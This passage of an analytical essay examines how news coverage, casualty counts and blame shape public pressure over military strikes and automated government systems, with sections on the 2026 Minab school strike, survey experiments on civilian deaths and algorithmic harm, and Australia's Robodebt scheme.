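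The link between Israeli attacks and news pressure came from attacks with heavy weapons, such as missiles and artillery, and from attacks in crowded areas. Of the operations with heavy weapons, 68% killed someone, compared with 34.4% of all Israeli operations. Targeted killings, which the army carries out whenever it can reach the person, showed no significant link to news pressure. Palestinian attacks showed no such timing, perhaps because armed groups want coverage, which brings recruits and money, and because several independent factions would have had to coordinate.

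The attacks came the day before the busy news, even though American networks were more likely to cover an attack on the day it happened. A government that wanted no coverage would have done better to attack on the busy days themselves. Durante and Zhuravskaya found the likely reason for the timing by coding the content of news reports on NBC and CNN. Same-day and next-day reports were equally likely to give the number of victims, but next-day reports were much more likely to tell the personal stories of dead civilians and interview their relatives. The timing therefore mainly avoided these personal reports. This fits Schelling's observation about identified lives and suggests that at least one government had reached the same conclusion.

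Durante and Zhuravskaya infer the motive from the timing of attacks, but they also have some direct evidence. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, soon to become head of the Israeli army, told a symposium that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark because they were harder to photograph then. A wish to avoid diplomatic pressure could also explain part of the pattern, since some of the American political events would have kept officials in Washington busy as well as journalists, but it explains the timing around sports events less well. The timing also does not show that the tactic protected American support for Israel, although the sports-match test in the Afghan study suggests that it could have.

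### Drone strikes that a president wanted people to see

American drone strikes followed a different pattern. *Strategic Drones* (Alfano, Clarr and colleagues, 2025) studied strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. Under Barack Obama, the share of weeks with a strike averaged 76%. It rose by 35 percentage points in the five weeks before presidential and midterm elections, then returned to its usual level. The increase can't simply be added to the average, because the total would exceed 100%. The estimate is better evidence that strikes became more common than of exactly how much, and it comes from only four elections, or 20 pre-election weeks.

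Weather provides a useful check because drones cannot easily strike through cloud and the US government cannot control cloud cover. According to leaked military documents, American forces had 60 days from approval to carry out a strike. When unusually cloudy skies prevented strikes in one country before an election, the military tended to carry them out late in the 60 days or to strike in one of the other three countries instead. During the rest of the year, cloud in one country had no effect on strikes in the others.

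Alfano and colleagues think Obama used drone strikes to win approval. Polls found between 48% and 83% support for the strikes, which put no American pilots in danger. Before elections, he was more likely to mention recent strikes in his speeches. Piloted airstrikes, which were less popular, did not become more common.

The researchers found no similar rise under Donald Trump. He had passed much of his authority over drone strikes to the military, and he posted about 30% more often on Twitter before elections. But his first term included only two national elections, so the lack of a rise is weaker evidence than it would be over a longer period.

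Drone strikes were also more likely in weeks when cable news was more critical of the president. That link disappeared when a major disaster dominated the news. Apparently, Israeli planners looked for days crowded with other news because they expected criticism, and an American president who expected approval had no reason to do the same.

This finding supports the idea that leaders manage what the public sees of a war, but it counts against the assumption that publicity restrains them. If the researchers are right, publicity encouraged more strikes. The public mostly saw the strike and its intended target. In a 2015 Pew poll, 58% of Americans approved of drone strikes against extremists in countries such as Pakistan. The question was about extremists, and the civilians who died beside them were much less visible. Survey experiments have tested how people respond when they learn about civilian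 deaths, but outside an experiment, someone has to count those deaths before the public can learn about them.

A more recent episode looks more like the Israeli case. In October 2026 the White House said that the United States would not resume attacks on Iran before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to ABC News' *US and Israel drawing up plans to resume attacks on Iran post-election* (2026). The president may have expected the attacks to be unpopular, but he could also have had military or diplomatic reasons to wait.

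### Counting foreign civilians

In July 2016 Obama signed an order requiring the Director of National Intelligence to publish a yearly total of American strikes outside areas of active hostilities, with estimates of how many fighters and civilians had died. The first release reported 64 to 116 civilian deaths in 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths over roughly the same period. Officials said they had intelligence unavailable to outsiders, but they released only totals, so nobody could identify the strikes on which the two counts differed.

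The Trump administration did not publish the figures due in 2018. In March 2019 Trump revoked the section of the order that required publication and left the rest in force. His administration called the requirement superfluous, partly because Congress had already required the Pentagon to report each year on civilian deaths in its operations. The law Congress passed did not cover the CIA, which had carried out many of the strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, so the change removed CIA strikes from the public totals.

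The Pentagon's yearly reports gave much lower figures than outside groups did. For 2020, the Pentagon counted 23 civilian deaths, while Airwars, a London-based non-profit that documents civilian harm from military action, counted at least 102. Airwars researchers work through local news, social media posts and relatives' accounts, often in Arabic. For each reported incident, they publish their sources and a grade for the strength of the evidence. They can include deaths that no pilot saw, but they depend on somebody nearby being able to post or publish, and false or duplicated claims can get in. The Pentagon's method can miss deaths because a drone camera above a collapsed building does not show who was inside.

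ProPublica traces the next change to several well-publicised disasters. A 2015 attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people, and three strikes in one week of March 2017 killed nearly 200 people in Syria and Iraq. Lawmakers pressed Defense Secretary James Mattis, who ordered a review. The review came out in 2019, but the pandemic and the racial justice protests soon pushed the subject out of the news. In August 2021, a missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. That strike and a *New York Times* investigation of other air strikes pushed the Pentagon to adopt a civilian harm plan in 2022.

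The plan required staff to map where civilians were before an attack, investigate reports of harm afterwards and use the lessons in training. About 200 people worked on it, about 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Critics of the plan argued that the laws of war already protected civilians and that more oversight would make commanders hesitate. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, complained that the military was still slow to compensate victims and that outsiders could not easily monitor some of the new policies.

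Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's Pentagon dismantled most of this work in 2025, about 90% of it according to former staff who spoke to ProPublica. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, cut its team from ten people to one, then refilled "a handful" of posts to help with the war in Iran. The center still exists because the Pentagon cannot formally close it without the approval of Congress. This complicates Downs's claim that institutions created during a burst of public interest outlast it. A count like Peters and Hogwood's would include the center as a surviving organisation, even though most of the people who did its work have left.

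### The strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. At about 10:45 that morning, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school stood a few yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that protects its political system. The building had once been part of the base, but maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013.

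Several death tolls are in circulation:

- Minab's general prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in early April, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. The dead included 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a pregnant teacher's unborn child.
- Bloomberg, which DeCamp also cites, puts the number of dead children at 123.
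- Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, Egypt Independent reports.
- On 11 March, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave a total of at least 175, while OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165.

The prosecutor's figure is probably the most useful, because it breaks the dead down by group and is lower than the totals in the early American reports. But it comes from an official of one side in the war. The breakdown includes 73 boys among the dead pupils, so the common description of the building as a girls' school is wrong.

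### How the deaths became known

Photographs of small coffins and rows of new graves spread around the world within days. They showed that children had died, but not who had fired the missile. On 7 March Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran". Hegseth, standing beside him, said the matter was under investigation.

The next day Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public images and data, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. Iranian state media later showed fragments of a Tomahawk at the site. The United States was the only country in the war known to have these missiles. By 11 March, a US official had told reporters anonymously that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and the military had opened a formal investigation.

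Outsiders were able to trace the strike to the United States in less than two weeks because the missile was recognisable, somebody had filmed it, and officials talked. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

### Maven and the rival explanations

Tracing the strike to the process that selected the school is much harder. The military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data to help staff find and rank targets. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran within it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), in an article that Airwars has archived, reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify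 points of interest. The two accounts could describe the same procedure, with human staff deciding whether a suggestion becomes a target, or they could disagree about how much the software decided.

One explanation is that the military's database was outdated. An American analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. The military still listed the building as a naval facility, and the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report that The Decoder summarises. Investigators also found that some of the systems did not share information. This explanation has the most specific evidence, and it doesn't require any AI, because a clerk working from the same list could have made the same mistake.

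Former members of the civilian harm teams say that without the staff cuts, they would have mapped the area around the base months before the war and checked the list of places that forces must not strike. Those checks could have caught the error. But the cuts cannot have created it, because the analyst wrote the note in 2019, and the error went uncorrected even when the program had its full staff. Nobody knows whether planning for this war would have prompted someone to look again. The former staff also have an interest in defending their program.

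The unreleased inquiry named overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images, according to the Bloomberg report that DeCamp relays. Sources who spoke to Semafor blamed people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the base in Minab was a fixed site that it had identified long before. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "overreliance" describes a human failure, in which people accept what software gives them without checking it.

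The three explanations could also have worked together. If software suggests 1,000 targets and one person has 12 hours to check them for civilians, each target gets about 43 seconds. With ten people, each target would get about seven minutes. This is only an illustration, because planners prepare many targets before a war and other staff check them too. But it shows how an old error that a careful reader might notice in seven minutes could go unnoticed when the software speeds up and the team shrinks. Reuters found that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

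Choosing between these explanations would require records that only the military has, such as records of whether Maven displayed the building as a target, what the person who approved it could see, and how many other suggestions staff rejected that day. Central Command would not say whether AI had a role, citing the pending investigation. Someone who saw every photograph from Minab would still not know whether the remedy was to update a database, rehire the advisers or restrict the software.

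### The unreleased inquiry

Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the delay since then on the need to further examine failures that went back years and might involve several layers of mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had put off a related intelligence review. More than 120 days after the strike, there was still no final accounting, according to an Associated Press reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

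On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told other Pentagon staff that the public would not see the report before the elections on 3 November. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. By then, seven and a half months after the strike, the administration had not admitted responsibility. If it held the report back because of the vote, its officials must have thought the findings could still influence voters who already knew about the dead children.

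The Pentagon responded very differently to the Kabul strike of 2021. It first defended the strike, then admitted the error after 19 days, once reporters had shown that the driver was an aid worker. It then apologized, and the civilian harm plan came a year later. The Minab strike killed about 15 times as many people, and its victims were at least as visible, so neither the death toll nor the publicity can explain the weaker response to Minab. The difference may be due to the change in leaders, or to the 2021 admission, which gave officials and reporters an agreed error to work from, but two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations.

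Congress has responded mostly by demanding information. In June 2026 senators added a provision to the yearly defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel spending until the Pentagon released information about the school and about American strikes on boats (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). The restriction would apply to 75% of his travel budget (Scott, 2026, *Senate Moves To Block Hegseth Travel Funds Over Iran School Strike*). The defence law for 2026 had already held back a quarter of the same budget until the Pentagon handed over video of the boat strikes.

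In July lawmakers again demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. One of its articles tied the school strike to the dismantling of civilian protections.

The travel limit takes effect only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House version of the defence bill, H.R. 8800, under floor action. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cites the defence authorisation by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. At that stage, the limit was only a proposal. Even if it becomes law, it may not make the findings public. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel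 funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) describes the condition as the Pentagon submitting its investigation, which could mean giving Congress a classified report.

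## Experiments on how people react to victims and to machines that cause harm

People learned about the Minab school from photographs, videos, officials and rival news reports that appeared within days of each other, so it is hard to say which of these affected opinion, or whether any did. Experiments can separate such influences. Researchers write several versions of a story, randomly assign each participant one version and ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions.

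These experiments remove most of what makes harm hard to see. Researchers tell participants about the harm, so participants don't have to detect it, trace it to its cause or come across it in the news. Participants also usually answer within minutes, before they could complain, vote or forget. The experiments therefore measure immediate reactions, but they can't show whether anyone would have learned of the harm otherwise or done anything about it.

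### How much the number of deaths matters

Mueller's equation uses a running total of casualties. Gartner (2008), in *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War*, looked separately at recent deaths and at the trend in six experiments with almost 3,000 participants, three about the Iraq War and three about invented military interventions. Higher recent casualties and a rising trend both reduced support. Gartner argues that people use deaths to judge where a war is heading. A month with 100 deaths looks like progress after a month with 200, but like a setback after a month with 50. People can only react this way if somebody publishes comparable counts, which a benefits office can't do if it logs its errors as routine checks.

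Deaths are also a shrinking share of casualties. According to Fazal's *Military Medicine and the Changing Costs of War*, for centuries about three soldiers were wounded for each one killed, but better medicine raised the ratio to between 10 and 17 in the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In survey experiments reported in Fazal's *Life and Limb* (2021), the general public barely distinguished fatal from non-fatal casualties, while people with close military ties distinguished them better. That could mean most people care about the wounded as much as the dead, or that they pay little attention to either. Fetzer and colleagues cite the same work for a different result, that the number of casualties had no effect.

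The number of civilian deaths did affect people's views in the most detailed experiments on foreign civilians. *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (Johns and Davies, 2019) reports surveys of 2,072 Americans and 2,628 Britons, conducted in 2010. Participants read about possible air strikes by their own country, including an expert's estimate of how many civilians would die, and rated their support from 0 to 6. In one scenario the target was an unnamed country with a secret nuclear weapons programme, and in another it was an Iranian nuclear plant. In a third experiment, run only in Britain, participants read a mock newspaper report of a strike that had already happened and were asked how justifiable it was.

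| Scenario | Civilian deaths compared | Change, United States | Change, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed country | 100 against no mention | −0.16 (significant only at the 10% level) | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Unnamed country | 3,000 against no mention | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Iran | 500 against 50 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Iran | 5,000 against 50 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| Iran | 50,000 against 50 | −0.36 | −0.52 |
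| Newspaper report | 100 against 10 | – | −0.33 |

The effects are consistent but small. Raising the expected deaths in Iran a thousandfold lowered support by 6% of the scale in the United States and 9% in Britain. In the unnamed-country scenario, Americans were 0.39 points more willing to bomb a Muslim country than a Christian one, a bigger difference than 3,000 deaths made. But the deaths reduced support by about the same amount whether the victims were Muslim or Christian.

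A fourth experiment compared the effects of foreign civilian deaths and British troop deaths on support. It gave each of 2,605 Britons one of ten estimates, from 5 to 5,000 deaths. Each step up to the next estimate reduced support by 0.09 points if the dead would be British troops and by about 0.05 if they would be local civilians. Between the lowest and highest estimates, support fell by roughly 0.8 points for troop deaths and 0.45 for civilian deaths, though the difference between the two is significant only at the 10% level.

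Johns and Davies say their results show the potential for a public reaction, not the actual effect of any war. They also searched *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 2003 to 2011 and found that reports of civilian deaths in Iraq often disputed the number or left it out. Newspaper readers therefore often lack the information that affected participants most.

Knowing about civilian deaths may not be enough to reduce public support for a war. In 1991 American aircraft bombed a bunker at Amiriyah, in Iraq, and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. One poll found that 92% of Americans had heard about it, but support for the war did not fall. This is only one case, and other events in the war could have hidden a small drop in support.

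Survey questions can also produce larger effects than news would. When Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler asked Americans about an invented military action, support was 17 points lower if the question mentioned 2,000 civilian deaths. Johns and Davies object that such a question gives people an argument against the action just as they are deciding whether to support it. To reduce this problem, they mentioned the deaths within a longer story, which may be one reason they found smaller effects.

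*Framing the Exit* (2025) analyzes 233 poll results on withdrawing American troops from wars. Features of the question explained 28% of the variation in support for withdrawal, while features of the war, including casualties, explained 14%. Support was about 26 points lower when the question described withdrawal as a victory for the enemy. After accounting for wording, support for withdrawal was still higher when casualties were higher.

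Average reactions also hide differences between groups. *Polarization and US foreign policy* reports three experiments by Carrie Lee in which conservatives' support for military operations changed less than liberals' as casualties rose, whichever party the president belonged to. A government whose supporters are mostly conservative might therefore face less pressure from the same number of deaths.

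### When civilian deaths raise support for involvement

In all of these experiments, whenever deaths clearly affected support for force, they reduced it. In *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*, Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024) found that deaths increased Americans' support when somebody else had done the killing. Most of their studies concerned Ukraine.

| Sample | Comparison | Effect on support for American involvement |
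|---|---|---|
| 1,200 Democrats and Republicans, recruited online | Over 100,000 Ukrainian civilian casualties, against a general text about the war | +0.24 on a 7-point scale |
| 800, nationally representative | The same | +0.18 |
| 800, balanced by party and sex | Over 100,000 civilian casualties, against as many military ones | +0.22 |
| 300, nationally representative | 100,000 civilian casualties in an unnamed ally, against none | +40 percentage points in the probability of supporting the ally |

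The general text described the situation as "very complicated", which may have discouraged some people from helping Ukraine and so exaggerated the effect of civilian casualties in the first two rows. The comparison with military casualties avoids this problem and gives a similar result. The estimate in the last row looks much larger because it covers the whole range from no casualties to 100,000, and because participants compared pairs of conflicts instead of rating one.

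Participants who read about civilian casualties also reported more empathy, and Kraitzman and colleagues think this explains the extra support. Their statistical models fit better when empathy led to support than when support led to empathy. But they did not vary empathy, so their evidence that it increases support is correlational.

The experiment with unnamed countries also varied how many civilians the ally had harmed in the enemy country. These casualties had no significant effect on support for the ally, although participants saw them on the same screen and in the same format. Participants in Johns and Davies' experiments did react to civilian deaths in a hostile state, but their own government would have been responsible for those deaths.

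Publicity about harm can therefore create pressure without determining what people will demand. Their demands depend on who did the harm, who suffered it and what remedy is on offer. Reports of wrongly stopped benefits could lead people to demand that the office switch off its software, but could equally lead them to demand better software or more caseworkers. An official who wants to keep the system could relieve some of that pressure by buying a new version.

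People also care whether a harm was deliberate. In six survey experiments by Roblin, support for using force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional, Inkstick reports. Public opinion outside experiments may follow the same pattern. Johns and Davies note that reports of American guards deliberately abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq lowered support for that war, unlike the bombing of the Amiriyah bunker. Most errors by automated systems would look accidental, at least until somebody shows that the operator knew about them.

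Outside control can reduce blame too. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* describes a survey experiment from March 2021 that varied why a country used drones and who set the limits meant to protect civilians. Respondents saw strikes as more legitimate under limits that several countries had agreed on than under limits a country had set for itself. When drones were supporting a battlefield operation, the shared limits could clear the country of moral blame for civilian deaths. If this carries over to software, an operator that hires an outside auditor could face less anger over an error even if the auditor did nothing to prevent it.

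### Drones and the willingness to use force

Critics worry that drones make war too easy to start, because voters would no longer see their own soldiers die. Consistent with this worry, a June 2014 poll found that 56% of Americans favoured drone strikes against the Islamic State, while 43% favoured strikes by piloted aircraft.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested the idea by showing participants mock news stories about a planned American attack. The stories differed only in whether the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Some participants came from a YouGov panel matched to the American population. Others came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers tend to be younger and more liberal. Both groups gave similar answers.

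Respondents supported drone attacks more than attacks with ground troops. In a separate experiment that varied several features of an attack at once, the advantage of drones was moderate, about as large as the effect of the respondent's gender or of the attack's chance of success. People who read about drones expected far fewer American military deaths than the other groups, but as many civilian deaths and the same chance of success. The extra support therefore seemed to come from concern for American troops and to have little to do with a belief that drones are more accurate.

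However, changing one word in a story can change what readers assume about the rest of it. People who read that the military will send a drone may imagine a remote place too dangerous for troops, while people who read about ground troops may picture a different place and a different enemy. The two groups would then be judging different missions, and researchers could not tell how much of the difference in their judgments was due to the weapon. This would violate what methodologists call *information equivalence*, the requirement that the versions differ only in what the researcher intends to vary.

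In three experiments reported in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) therefore led participants to believe that the weather, rather than anything about the mission, had decided whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Support no longer differed between the two. Walsh was an author of both works, so he was correcting his own earlier result.

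The correction is a problem for the theory that people favour drones because they save soldiers' lives, since ground troops would still be at risk whatever the weather. One possible explanation is that readers think sending troops must be fairly safe if the choice can depend on the weather. The original experiments may still better reflect how people respond to a real announcement, because in real life people also guess why their leaders chose a drone. But those experiments provide much weaker evidence that the weapon itself makes people more willing to use force.

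### One victim or many

Psychologists have tested Schelling's observation about known and statistical lives, which they call the *identifiable victim effect*. In the best-known test, *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then let them donate some of the money to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of Rokia's story.

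Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 estimates and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which explains about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was clearer when participants saw a photograph of a single child in poverty who was not responsible for her situation.

Even this average may be too high. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same estimates and found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals favour positive results. They then repeated parts of the study by Small and colleagues with about 1,000 people and found no identifiable victim effect. Participants in the repeat only said what they would donate, whereas those in the original gave away money they had just earned, which may partly explain the different result. Maier and colleagues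 suggest that people give about the same amount whether they are helping one child or millions.

In Johns and Davies' experiment, participants read newspaper reports about a wartime strike. Every version told the story of one dead civilian, who was a man of 35, a woman of 35 or a boy of two, and some versions added a photograph of the victim, either healthy or injured. Participants felt 0.26 points more uncomfortable when the victim was the woman than when it was the man, and slightly less uncomfortable when they saw a photograph of the victim healthy than when they saw no photograph. Neither the type of victim nor the photographs changed how justifiable they thought the strike was. The number of deaths affected that judgement but not their discomfort. Because every report described an individual victim, the experiment cannot show whether describing one affects people's reactions.

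Identifying a victim can also mean saying which side they were on. *What I don't know can hurt you* describes a 2016 study in which 464 American adults judged whether a US pilot in Iraq should fire a missile at a farmhouse, killing a maker of chemical weapons and one other person. Participants either did not learn who the other person was or read that he was innocent, another fighter or someone with ties to the enemy. They found the strike more acceptable when they did not know who he was. This could matter for a benefits system that looks for fraud, because people who know nothing about a claimant with a high fraud score may assume that he did something wrong.

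These studies give little reason to think that a single name and face will reliably produce public pressure. The Israeli planners who seemed to time attacks to avoid next-day interviews with victims' relatives may have overestimated how much such stories matter. But charity appeals and surveys lack much of what a real story can lead to, including follow-up reports, lawsuits and relatives who keep calling the press.

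### Outrage at people and at algorithms

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked whether people are as angry when a company's hiring algorithm rejects qualified women as when a person does. Their eight studies included people recruited online, a roughly representative sample and technology workers. Participants were less outraged when the algorithm did it, and they were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable.

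Bigman and colleagues attribute the gap to motive. People can suspect a manager of disliking women, but few think an algorithm dislikes anyone. This fits Roblin's finding that intentional harm reduces support more than accidental harm does. The gap also applied to good outcomes, since a company received less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did.

Later research in China supports the result. Liying Xu and colleagues (2022) ran six experiments and found that people had less desire to punish discrimination by an algorithm than by a human, partly because they thought the algorithm had less free will. This desire was stronger when the algorithm seemed more human. In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand after a harmful error by an algorithm than after one by a person. This difference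 shrank when the company gave the algorithm human features.

Studies of car crashes have had mixed results on whether people blame machines more than humans. Joo-Wha Hong and colleagues (2020) described a crash to participants in which the driver was either a human or an AI, and participants blamed the AI more. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied cars in which a person and a machine share control. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. But if both made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

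These results may be compatible. Discrimination is wrong largely because of the attitude behind it, so an actor without attitudes seems less guilty. People judge driving more by competence, and they may expect a machine to drive better than a person. The crash and hiring studies don't test this explanation directly, because they also differ in many other ways, including how severe the harm is.

A wrongly scored benefit claim is a mistake in a technical task, like a car crash, but nobody meant any harm and the victim is alive. It also usually involves a caseworker who could have checked the score. If Awad and colleagues' result applies outside cars, people would blame the caseworker and give too little attention to the software. This would make it harder to correct the other claims the software scored wrongly, because disciplining one caseworker would leave the software running.

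The problem with the drone experiments could also affect the hiring studies. Someone who reads that an algorithm rejected women may picture a large company with thousands of applicants, while someone told about a biased manager may picture a small office. How this would affect the results is unclear, since a larger number of victims ought to increase outrage. A version of McDonald and Walsh's solution could help. Researchers could tell participants that a staff shortage on one day had determined whether an algorithm or a manager sorted the applications.

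Participants in all of these studies also knew from the start whether an algorithm was responsible. Outside the studies, a rejected applicant or benefit claimant may never find out. The outrage gap would therefore reduce pressure even in the few cases where somebody had traced the harm to the software.

### Which AI risks people find most compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey of 1,063 Americans, held on 20 and 21 October 2025, used 18 short messages, three for each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and saw each message about three times on average.

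Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the exact wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Those about inequality, mental health and the risk of human extinction scored lower, with extinction last. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score. The other two messages on that theme averaged around zero, which means people picked them as best and worst about equally often.

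Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns should talk about concrete, everyday harms. The ranking partly supports this, but it is relative, so one of the 18 messages would have come first even if none had appealed to people. The survey also did not count petitions or letters, so it measured which message people preferred, not whether they would act. None of the six themes was about wrong decisions by a government office. Inequality was probably the closest, and it appealed most to people aged 25 to 34.

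The researchers, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, want more public pressure for AI regulation, but their evidence suggests it is weak. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Internet searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The timing fits the idea that a few identified deaths can draw attention to a whole subject, although a search takes far less effort than a complaint to a regulator.

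Even the theme people find most compelling may not lead them to make political demands. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, much as a benefit claimant might blame the way he filled in the form.

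## Harm spread over many people: benefit, debt and accounting systems

Official inquiries and courts have examined four cases in which a public body relied on software to accuse thousands of people of owing money or stealing it. Many of the accused thought at first that they had made a mistake. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system applied fixed rules to benefit claims. Horizon, which the British Post Office used for its branch accounts, was ordinary accounting software with faults. Only the Dutch tax office, in the childcare benefits affair, used machine learning, but the rule that ruined many families there could have been applied without a computer.

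In these four cases, the files listed the victims as debtors, fraudsters or thieves, whereas the official notice of a soldier's death identifies the victim and the cause. Anyone who relied on counts from those files could have concluded that the software was working well.

### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but tax records gave totals for much longer periods. From July 2015, the department that paid benefits used an automated process to compare those records with the income people had reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the process divided a year's pay by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If that figure was higher than the reported income, the department asked for proof and demanded money back if the person provided none.

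Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had worked full time for the first half of a financial year and claimed a student payment in the second half, according to an article by the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford on Austaxpolicy. With invented figures and simplified benefit rules, the error in a case like hers works as follows:

- She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000, and then nothing for the 13 fortnights in which she studies.
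- While studying, she correctly reports no income and receives A$400 a fortnight.
- The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she was studying.
- Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$400. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$100, so the software finds an overpayment of A$300 in each of 13 fortnights.
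- The department demands A$3,900, to which it could add a 10% recovery fee. She owes nothing.

Averaging could also work in a person's favour. Under the same rules, someone who claims all year and earns A$800 one fortnight and nothing the next is entitled to A$200 in the first and A$400 in the second. The software would average the income to A$400 and find no debt. The method did most damage to people who had earned their money outside the period of their claim. Whiteford, an expert witness to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, found that among recipients with earnings, under 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of the unemployed had a stable income over a year.

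In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Richard Glenn (2017) reported that before automation, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for records. Under the automated system, the department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17 and left people to find their own payslips, some more than five years old.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million, according to the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The average claim was about A$4,100, a large sum for someone on benefits but less than a lawsuit would cost. Olson's theory of diffuse costs predicts that few people would sue alone over that amount.

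The letters gave people little reason to suspect the software. They mentioned a difference between tax records and reported income, and Glenn found that many people did not realise the department would average their pay. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment on an earlier settlement, Murphy (2021) wrote that many people had told the court they felt ashamed at being called welfare cheats. Pro Bono Australia reported that many of those who wrote to a Senate inquiry in 2017 withheld their names or asked for confidentiality, and that the inquiry's chair took this as a sign of intimidation.

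Glenn's office received 241 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and January 2017. The department sent debt notices under the scheme to 126,571 people in 2016. These figures suggest about two complaints to the Ombudsman for every thousand people notified, though the two periods only partly overlap and people also complained elsewhere. The complaints still helped prompt an investigation, probably because so many arrived together. The government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week before Christmas 2016, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

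### Why Robodebt survived its publicity

Lawyers in the department responsible for benefits policy had warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected the method in about 29 cases, Murphy notes. The department neither appealed nor changed the method. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, an appeal would have made the cases public. A person who won could have their own debt cancelled, but others had no easy way to learn of the decision.

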